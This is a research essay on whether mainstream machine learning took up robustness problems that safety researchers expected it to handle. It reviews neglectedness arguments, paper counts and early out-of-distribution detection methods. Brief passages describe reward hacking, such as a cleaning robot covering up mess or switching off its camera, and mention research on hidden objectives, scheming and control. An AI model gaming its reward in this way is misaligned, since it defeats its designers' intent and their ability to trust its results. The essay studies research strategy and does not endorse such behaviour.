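# Did mainstream machine learning take up the empirical problems of AI safety, as was predicted?

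## The prediction that mainstream machine learning would handle robustness

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, which can range from a self-driving car crash to human extinction. In the early 2010s, only a small number of researchers worked with the most extreme harms in mind. Some of them chose problems that they expected others to neglect. They reasoned that universities and companies would make machine learning systems robust for their own purposes, so people who worried about advanced AI should work on something else.

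This reasoning depends on a prediction about other researchers, which can now be checked against about a decade of research. "Mainstream machine learning" here means academic and industrial research done for ordinary scientific or commercial reasons, without a stated concern about advanced AI. "Safety-motivated researchers" are people who chose a problem because they think it bears on the risks of advanced AI. The distinction depends on motive rather than employer, so an engineer at Google could belong to either group. A problem counts as "taken up" once researchers without a safety motive do most of the work on it.

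### The problems

A machine learning model's measured accuracy is a reliable guide only for data similar to its training data. Under distribution shift, the data a model receives in use comes from a different probability distribution than its training data, and without further assumptions, a low error rate on the training distribution guarantees nothing about the error rate in use. Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Engineers train a car to drive in dry conditions, and then it starts to rain. A robust car might learn to handle the wet road as it drives, or it might detect that conditions are unfamiliar and pull over.

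The prediction assigned four problems to mainstream machine learning, namely distribution shift, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, calibration and adversarial robustness. Distribution shift occurs when a model receives inputs that differ from its training data. OOD detection flags such inputs so that nobody trusts the model's answers blindly. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence, about 800 of them are correct. Adversarial robustness is correct behavior on inputs that someone chose deliberately to cause failure, such as a photograph with small pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel it.

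Safety-motivated researchers did most of the early work on three other problems. The first is reward misspecification, in which the training objective differs from what the designers want. A model can then engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on that objective without doing what the designers intended. The second is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily check unaided. The third is interpretability for auditing, which means examining a model's internals to check whether it has learned hidden or unwanted objectives.

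*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is the source of much of this vocabulary. It lists five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its camera (reward hacking). It has to treat a stray phone differently from a candy wrapper, although its owner cannot answer a question about every object (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned on a factory floor could be dangerous in an office (robustness to distributional shift).

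The list works as common ground because readers can find it sensible without having a view about extinction. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that someone who considers existential risk ridiculous can read the whole paper without difficulty. The list does not match the seven problems one for one. Side effects and reward hacking both belong under reward misspecification, OOD detection and calibration both address distributional shift, and interpretability is not among the five.

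### From neglectedness to a division of labor

Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives, or will receive, relative to its importance. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, weigh it together with importance and tractability. The argument for considering it is that adding people to a problem has diminishing returns. Suppose, as a rough model, that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on the problem. Adding one person to a field of ten then produces ln(11/10), or about 0.095, units of progress, while adding one to a field of a thousand produces ln(1001/1000), or about 0.001, roughly a hundredth as much.

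Division-of-labor reasoning considers who will work on a problem in the future. If other people have their own reasons to solve a problem, they will solve it whether or not a safety-motivated researcher joins them, so the researcher's contribution would change little. The researcher should therefore choose a problem that nobody else has a reason to solve, even if the other problem is just as important and hardly anyone has started on it yet.

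The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of aligning smarter-than-human AI with human interests, made this reasoning an explicit rule. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), it asked which parts of the task researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler. For example, nobody knew how to write a program that produces as much diamond as possible, even if it could run on a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI then applied three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could already do productive mathematical work on it. It had to be uncrowded, meaning "not likely to be addressed during normal capabilities research" (ordinary work on making AI systems more capable). And it had to be critical, meaning that people could not safely hand it to a machine before solving it themselves.

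MIRI's definition of "uncrowded" is a forecast of what other AI researchers will eventually work on, although the word suggests a count of the people in a field today. The "critical" filter has a similar logic, since work that can safely be delegated to future machines need not be done now.

MIRI supported its forecast by distinguishing open problems that researchers could already solve in principle, given unlimited computing power, from those that nobody could yet solve even in principle. In MIRI's view, most of the AI field worked on the first kind, for which deep learning was the outstanding tool, while MIRI specialized in the second. The state of the field in mid-2015 broadly fitted this view. In June, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, whether anybody else worked on what MIRI did. Soares said he knew of no one else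 working toward a theoretical understanding of highly reliable advanced agents, but he expected a coming round of grants to bring many people into other kinds of long-term safety work. His own research team had three members, and a fourth was due in August.

One of the problems MIRI worked on did not clearly pass the filter. MIRI was trying to formalize logical uncertainty, which is reasoning about mathematical claims that one has not had time to work out. Soares granted that a good theory of it would quite likely bring powerful AI sooner, but he thought it was worth pursuing anyway. Capabilities researchers have a reason to look for results that speed up AI, however, which weakens the case that they will never address the problem.

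### Who made the prediction

MIRI did not name robustness when it set out these filters. The only empirical problem it described as one others were working on was the opacity of neural networks. It wrote that many AI researchers were building transparency tools, and that many more were working on theoretical foundations for deep learning. This makes it harder to trace the later prediction back to 2015, because interpretability for auditing, which is closely related to transparency, is one of the problems that safety-motivated researchers ended up advancing.

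MIRI used a robustness failure as an example in a different argument. In 2002 two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One design did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would not have oscillated in a room without that computer. An engineer would call this distribution shift. MIRI used it to argue that powerful search processes reach their goals by unexpected paths and that testing alone cannot rule such paths out, so designers need to understand the search itself. The argument did not address whether industry would take care of failures like this one.

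In a 2018 update on MIRI's research, Soares wrote that the institute's new projects did not aim to improve the robustness metrics of current systems. He thought that even after major strides in robustness, an advanced system built on the same principles would still be "too opaque to align in practice". His reason for leaving robustness alone was that it would be insufficient, not that others would handle it, so mainstream machine learning's record on robustness neither confirms nor refutes his argument.

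The prediction is therefore partly a reconstruction, not a public forecast that a whole community made in 2015 and then waited to test. MIRI supplied the form of the reasoning that year. The clear application to robustness, with reasons and dates, came from Critch in 2020, when some of what he described had already happened. Funders and researchers may well have said similar things in memos and interviews in between.

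Not all safety-motivated researchers shared the view, either. In October 2013 MIRI discussed its strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two young scientists at Stanford, Steinhardt and Amodei. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript and a summary of where the participants disagreed. Less than three years later, Steinhardt and Amodei included distributional shift in the list of problems for safety research in *Concrete Problems*. They would have had less reason to list it if they had expected mainstream researchers to deal with it unprompted.

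### The commercial argument

Critch was a research fellow at MIRI before he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He and David Krueger wrote a long report on how AI research relates to human survival, covering twenty-nine research directions, according to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). That November he followed it with a more opinionated essay. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives ten existing areas scores out of ten for neglect at three dates, and for how much contributions to each would help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. Four of the areas bear on the problems here. One is preference learning, which means learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI system.

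| Area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Side-effect minimization | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Only the 2030 column is a forecast. Critch assigned the 2015 scores in hindsight, and he called all the scores entirely subjective. For comparison, he gave agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical specialty, 9 for 2015, 8 for 2020 and 7 for 2030. He guessed that about half of the world's progress in that field happened at MIRI.

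Critch justified the low robustness scores by arguing that a company cannot sell a product that breaks when conditions change, so short-sighted self-interest is enough to make it work on the problem. He held that robustness to changing environments had never been particularly neglected in the history of automation and was unlikely to become so. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would roll out products without thinking about whether they were robust. He said the problems that stay neglected are "both hard and not profitable". His leading example was getting AI systems from different companies and countries to cooperate, since no single firm is accountable when they fail to.

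Critch's other scores follow from the same rule. Advertisers have always needed to model what people want, so preference learning was in no danger of neglect. Critch attributed the recent interest in learning reward functions from people to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. He regarded interpretability as a late starter. In 2020 he saw no big technology company far outcompeting its rivals through better visualization of its models, and no job advertisements for transparency engineers. He expected both to change within about ten years, once engineers' poor understanding of their own systems became the main obstacle to new products. Research on side effects had the weakest prospects, because companies feel less pressure to prevent damage that many parties cause together. Courts and regulators handle such damage badly, though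 they deal reasonably well with damage that has one responsible party.

This argument is hard to dispute as an account of what companies want, but it is much less convincing as a forecast of what they will achieve, because a company can want a robust product without knowing how to build one. Critch conceded to the Future of Life Institute that researchers do not fully know the mathematical principles of robustness, and that if they did, they would have built self-driving cars already. A company with a fragile system can also restrict the product to conditions in which it works, keep a human in charge, or accept a failure rate that customers tolerate. Each of these satisfies the commercial incentive but leaves the scientific problem unsolved.

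Critch also judged that robustness within reinforcement learning had been somewhat neglected in 2015 and was less so by 2020, partly because AI safety had grown as a field. By his account, then, commerce was not the only cause of the decline in neglect.

Critch also had a reason for working elsewhere that does not depend on the prediction. He rated robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, chiefly because companies would use progress in it to deploy more AI sooner. Someone who accepts this has grounds to avoid the area even if the mainstream ignores it completely. Still, he did not want to scare people off. He gave it 4 out of 10 for educational value and thought a job in robust software or robotics quite suitable for someone who wants to understand how a whole society might stay safe as its circumstances change.

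### Crowded is not the same as solved

Critch's neglect scores measure how much technical progress an area has made relative to how much he thinks it needs. He explicitly set aside whether the topic had enough "buzz", which matters to him only because it tends to bring progress later. So an area can be the subject of thousands of conference papers and still count as neglected.

A second set of ratings, from 2022, measures neglect in the more usual sense. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who had worked on robustness and OOD detection, published them with a co-author in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Hendrycks gave each area one to three dots, with more dots for more neglect, and based the ratings mostly on how many people, how much money and how many citations an area had. Adversarial robustness got one dot because numerous researchers already worked on it. Calibration,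 which he treated under the name of interpretable uncertainty, also got one. Anomaly detection, another name for OOD detection, got two because its most cited paper had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one adversarial robustness paper had more than 10,000. Three dots went to areas such as honest AI, which aims at models that assert only what they hold to be true, and power-averseness, which aims at models that avoid gaining more power than a task requires. Only a handful of people worked on power-averseness at the time.

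Critch and Hendrycks agree that robustness did not lack attention or incentive, but they seem to disagree about interpretability. Critch called it fairly neglected in 2020, with a score of 6, whereas two years later Hendrycks gave transparency a single dot, which marks a crowded field. Changes in the field over those two years might account for some of the gap, but their different definitions of neglect account for more. Hendrycks saw a large community and several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American defense research agency. He also gave transparency the lowest mark for tractability and complained that the field had missed goals it set itself, including finding a special function that another person had planted in a model. By Critch's definition, a field that misses its goals in this way is still neglected, even if many people work in it.

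Hendrycks also found gaps within the crowded areas. Academics rarely studied adversarial robustness in large systems because they lacked the computing power. Most of the research assumed attacks that made particular small changes to images, while he wanted defenses against attacks that nobody had specified in advance. Few people had examined whether a model stays calibrated when an adversary chooses its inputs, or how to detect anomalies in text. Incentives had not been enough to solve the robustness problem even where they were perhaps strongest. Hendrycks pointed to Tesla, which had tried to make its driving system robust with petabytes of task-specific data and had not succeeded by 2022.

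### Four tests

The advice to leave a problem to others is sound only if the others do the work, the work succeeds, it addresses the version of the problem that matters for advanced AI, and it does not depend on the people who were advised to work on other problems. These four conditions can be tested for each of the seven problems.

The question about attention is who does most of the research, and it can be studied by counting papers, authors, citations and funding. Gavin Leech used rough estimates of this kind in 2020 to argue that the academic contribution to AI safety was large. The main difficulty is that authors do not always state their motives. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and two colleagues wrote the 2021 survey *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academic readers, and Hendrycks later explained that it left out a full discussion of existential risk because many of those readers would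 not have been receptive. A count based on stated motives would therefore classify the survey as mainstream.

Progress means better results, usually measured by benchmark scores. Scores can rise because researchers find a method that fixes the problem or because models get better at everything. Hendrycks considered how much each area gains from general capability. He thought that adversarial robustness hardly gains at all, and that some general advances help calibration while others harm it. Either cause of improvement would fit the prediction, since the problem goes away without safety-motivated effort in both cases. But whether the improvement will continue depends heavily on what caused it.

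Fit is whether researchers study the version of a problem that matters for safety. In a typical paper on photo classifiers, the adversary is someone who alters pixels within a small fixed limit. Hendrycks worried about an AI system that optimizes against a learned proxy for human values and exploits every error in it. No fixed limit applies to that adversary, and nobody knows its methods beforehand, so a method that does very well against pixel changes can be useless against it. Similarly, a method that keeps a carmaker's accidents per million miles low may be inadequate for a system that must never fail in a certain way.

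Origin, meaning who started the work, is the test that an observer of the finished field is most likely to skip. If safety-motivated researchers defined a problem, built its first benchmarks and persuaded others to join, then mainstream dominance ten years later is evidence against the advice, even though it looks like a success for the prediction, because the field might not exist if everyone had followed the advice. The ratings contain hints of this. Critch partly credited the growth of AI safety for robustness work in reinforcement learning, and Hendrycks wrote that OOD detection had gained its many researchers after years of community building.

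## How many papers were written on each problem, and by whom

In the 2010s, safety-motivated researchers cited estimates of their field's size that covered only deliberate work on AI risk. These estimates left out the mainstream researchers whose behavior the prediction is about. In 2017 the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. In 2018 Seb Farquhar added up the field's funding and got $9.09 million, noting that this excluded anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI risk.

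### Leech's model of the academic contribution

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, quoted these figures and tried to estimate what they had missed. On one side he put organizations such as MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this community's work took place at universities, and he left that third out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. On the other side he put the rest of academic AI research, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists. He then needed the fraction of their work that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His formula for it is

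SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research.
- C is the share of AI research that aims at greater capabilities.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

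The product C × CS × SL covers capabilities research that happens to help with long-term safety, such as a method that makes a classifier less sensitive to noise. The product S × SL covers deliberate work on the safety of current systems, to the extent that it carries over to AGI.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers (not Leech's), suppose that 90% of AI research aims at capabilities and 2% at short-term safety, that 5% of capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety research carries over to long-term safety. Then SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0065. In a field of 90,000 people, that is equivalent to 585 people working on long-term safety.

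Leech then assumed that a unit of adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI, which reduces the 585 people in the example to 117. A review of the safety research published in 2019 included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. Even with the discount, the two groups would contribute about equally. Leech argued that the academic contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude, but he warned readers not to trust the averages his model produced.

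The result depends heavily on SL, because SL multiplies both terms. If only 1% of short-term safety research carries over, the 117 people become about 12. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety were different kinds of problem, academic work would have almost no relevance, however many academics there were. His estimate would have been higher if he had counted industry, which he thought published about a tenth as many papers as academia, or if he had given academia credit for its larger supply of senior researchers who can train junior ones.

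### The replies to Leech

The most critical reply came from a commenter named Buck. He gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that Leech's discount was too small. He thought alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people working on something else will rarely help with its core problems. He estimated that the safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, the safety community's 110 people would then make up 70% of the total, and academia's 585 would count as 47, a discount of about 92%.

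Buck also thought Leech's own examples fitted badly with his claim about relative productivity. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's goals from their behavior) and adversarial training. He had also named two pieces of work from the safety community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant than any of the nine. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting heads, and said he had used headcount because it was easier.

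No one in the discussion had a way to measure the discount. Vojta Kovařík asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher does not know that AI might pose an existential risk. He could imagine a loss of 10%, but 98% would not have surprised him much either. In the example, those losses would leave about 527 and 12 people, respectively. Another commenter expected the discount to grow over time, because a field branches out as it expands and makes slower progress on any problem outside its main interests.

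Another objection, from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, was that almost every problem benefits from adjacent research, so Leech's argument makes AI safety look less neglected than other causes only if safety benefits more than they do. Leech accepted this as a point about ranking causes, but he thought the absolute amount of help still mattered to people planning safety research. He said they need to know, "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?"

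That question is about the future, and another commenter, who largely agreed with Buck, drew the same distinction. This commenter strongly agreed that mainstream researchers would eventually do much more safety work, though perhaps in industry and never in academia. The commenter's arguments that other people would do some piece of work were about future work, not the work of 2020. A small academic contribution in 2020 would therefore not count against this division-of-labor reasoning. Leech thought that work driven by ordinary academic incentives might eventually outstrip the safety community's efforts.

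According to another reply, neglect of one research area does not matter if another can substitute for it, but if safety requires both, a large total can hide a gap that makes the rest of the work insufficient. Leech's model gives one number for all of academic AI, so it cannot reveal such a gap.

### Papers grouped by citation

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) gives separate paper counts for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains a map of scientific literature that groups papers into clusters based on which papers cite which.

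They began with a list of keywords, such as "adversarial example", "interpretability" and "wireheading" (a system's tampering with its own reward). They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and discarded the clusters on unrelated subjects, such as spelling correction and health records, which left 13. Finally, they read a random sample of abstracts from each cluster and dropped any in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

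| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |

The last column is the size of each cluster multiplied by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. That share has a margin of error of ten percentage points. Reward learning has a range because their main text and appendix give different shares for two of its clusters. For the one on learning from human feedback and demonstrations, the shares are 81% and 56%.

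One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, makes up most of the robustness total. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew fastest after about 2017. Toner and Acharya suspected that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems.

Their method could not test that suspicion. They left out "distributional shift" as a keyword because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. Their list also had no keyword for calibration or OOD detection. They could count papers on these subjects only if the papers fell into a cluster that qualified for other reasons, and none of the eight clusters centers on these subjects. The study is good evidence that adversarial robustness attracted a lot of attention, but it provides almost no evidence about the other three problems that the prediction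 assigned to the mainstream.

Toner and Acharya offered some evidence about motive. The reward learning clusters belong largely to robotics, and the most cited work in them is a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because objectives are hard to specify, but much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. Europe was close behind the United States in interpretability, and they thought this might be because of the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Complying with that law, like making robots more responsive, has little to do with advanced AI.

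They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, which they did not include in the total. Its most cited works include *Concrete Problems* and popular books on superintelligence. *Concrete Problems*, the most influential list of safety problems, was therefore grouped with the literature on AI risk, not with any of the robustness clusters. This suggests that the two groups of researchers mostly cited different work at the time, but the evidence is weak because the map assigns each paper to only one cluster.

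### A broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET, counts safety articles with a much broader definition. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, the category includes any research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This covers work on adversarial inputs, distribution shift, explainability, reward specification, bias and monitoring. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to reproduce their judgments. It kept the rules whose selections were right at least 74% of the time and used them to train a classifier. It then ran the classifier on all English-language AI articles in its database.

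ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) counted about 30,000 AI safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both totals were about 2% of AI research. ETO's latest data, for 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organization and puts the American share at 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) counts nearly 200,000 articles on medical AI for the same years, or roughly a tenth of all AI research. By that measure, the safety share has risen to a little under 3%.

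Most of the leading producers were large universities. Carnegie Mellon produced 646 articles, Tsinghua 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494. Among companies, Microsoft produced 326, IBM 241 and Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. Bosch's presence fits Critch's argument that companies need robust products, though the company totals are not broken down by problem.

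ETO does not break its total down into the seven problems, but its 2024 post lists OOD detection, data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning among the prominent, fast-growing clusters. This is more direct evidence of mainstream attention to OOD detection than anything in Toner and Acharya's study.

### Papers at the main conferences

A 2026 project examined a smaller set of publications in more detail. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety, which covered frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

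| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots became a widely used new kind of system for researchers to study.

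Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, so it overlaps with adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Several topics that safety-motivated researchers discuss a great deal have few papers. Scheming and deception has 34, agent foundations has 27, and control, which means limiting the damage that a possibly hostile model can do, has 9.

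The project also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers it could retrieve had such a link. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with a link rose from 5 to 150, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because the number without one rose from 4 to 804.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research within effective altruism, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, was the lead organization on the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila ranks this high partly because the project credited universities and institutes more freely than companies. Google DeepMind had at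 least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

These figures do not break down the funders by problem, so the tracked organizations could still have written most of the 164 papers on scalable oversight while contributing little to adversarial robustness.

### What the counts cover

| Problem | Toner and Acharya (papers in clusters) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
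| Distribution shift | No count | No count |
| OOD detection | No count | No count |
| Calibration | No count | No count |
| Adversarial robustness | 4,406 in the main cluster | 298, plus 286 on red-teaming |
| Reward misspecification | 4,039 on reward learning | 457 on alignment training |
| Scalable oversight | No separate count | 164 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 657 |

The top three rows are empty in both columns. Toner and Acharya did not search for these subjects, and the conference project gave detailed counts only for safety, while most papers on these subjects would belong in its separate class for general reliability. Interpretability for auditing is also hard to count separately, because the 5,004 papers include any attempt to make a model easier to understand, while the conference project put explainable AI in the reliability class and left only part of the subject under safety.

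The separate reliability class also helps explain the low numbers for adversarial robustness. The project found only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022, whereas Toner and Acharya's cluster on adversarial examples had 4,406 papers by 2021. Many of those appeared before 2019 or in other places, such as computer vision and security conferences, but the gap is so wide that the language model must also have put much of the ordinary work on image classifiers outside the safety class. Robustness probably had the most papers of the seven problems in 2020, although the conference figures alone make it look like a tiny field.

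The percentages are as hard to compare as the totals. Toner and Acharya's 15,197 papers made up less than 1% of 1.9 million papers in AI clusters. ETO's share is higher mainly because it counts more kinds of research as safety. The conference project defines safety narrowly but still reaches 8.3% for 2026, because its denominator leaves out the vast applied literature in fields such as medicine and its data run two years later. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) counted safety and reliability papers together in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They found 1,178 among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, or about 12%.

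A language model given only a title and an abstract will also misclassify some papers, but random errors cannot account for the growth. In 2019 the model classified 9 of 2,701 papers as safety. Even if all nine labels were wrong, the same error rate would have produced only about 40 false labels in 2026, when the model classified 999 papers as safety. A change in wording is harder to rule out, because researchers may now describe work as safety that they would have called robustness in 2019. That would raise the count without any change in the research.

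The figure of 150 papers out of 954 is a lower bound on the number linked to safety organizations, because the project checked only the affiliations on the first page and the start of the acknowledgments. It estimated that it missed about 10% of the affiliations, and correcting for that raises the 2026 share by only a percentage point or two. Affiliation is also a poor guide to motive, which is a larger source of uncertainty. A professor who worries about advanced AI but has ordinary government funding counts as an outsider, while a doctoral student who takes Open Philanthropy's money for a project they would have done anyway counts as part of the safety community. Most of the 804 unlinked papers may well come from people without a safety motive, but nobody has checked.

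*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database that now has close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler started with about 350 safety papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to select the ones that were clearly about safety. The compiler considers most of the papers in the database insubstantial and thinks the vast majority come from academics who want publications and citations rather than a lower chance of catastrophe. This is one reader's impression, but it raises the disagreement over Leech's discount again, this time for a much larger field.

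Paper counts also miss work that nobody publishes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving out of academia and into AI companies. This can be consistent with the growth in papers from outside the tracked organizations, because companies increasingly keep their findings internal, as Strauss and colleagues note. Dan, a commenter on Leech's post, described installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, where distribution shift was a huge problem. His team had to build additional models to catch unusual scans and check that each image showed the right body part. He believed that every major company deploying machine learning faced similar difficulties. Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to do this kind of work and little reason to publish it, so paper counts probably understate mainstream effort most for the problems that the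 prediction assigned to industry.

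## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Dan's team built extra models, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, to catch unusual hospital scans. Without one, a chest X-ray classifier will give a diagnosis for any image, even a picture of a knee, because it can only choose among the labels in its training data.

### Older versions of the problem

Researchers worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs long before deep learning. A classifier with a reject option can withhold a label when none is likely enough. This helps with ambiguous inputs, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, but the classifier may still give one label a high probability when the input is of a new kind.

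Anomaly detection searches for data points that do not fit with the rest. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that deviates markedly from the others around it. That definition does not specify how to measure deviation or how much is "marked". Novelty detection is nearly the same task, except that its training data contain only normal examples. In open-set recognition, a classifier is trained on K classes but receives inputs from N classes in use. It has to label inputs from the K familiar classes correctly and flag those from the other N − K.

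Open-set recognition reached deep learning slightly before the term "OOD detection" emerged. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, call OpenMax, a method from 2016, the first deep-learning approach to the open-set problem. OpenMax replaces a classifier's last step with one that also estimates how likely the input is to belong to any known class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and find that the neighboring fields had developed in isolation despite their common goals.

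### The softmax baseline

The method that most later work tried to beat came from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It works with an ordinary trained classifier and requires no retraining. For each input, the classifier computes a number z for every label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

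p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector takes the largest of these probabilities and flags the input if it falls below a threshold. Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives one image the logits 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the largest probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98. Another image gets the logits 2, 1 and 0, so its largest probability is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the first image and flags the second.

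Because results depend on the threshold, Hendrycks and Gimpel scored detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.90 and 0.60, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.80 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing at random gives 50%.

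The baseline depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, so it can work even when the probabilities are far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which labeled the noise with an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 95% when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of scenes. The results were worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

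### Later methods and a fair comparison

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. In the paper's headline result, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images that also passed from 34.7% to 4.3%.

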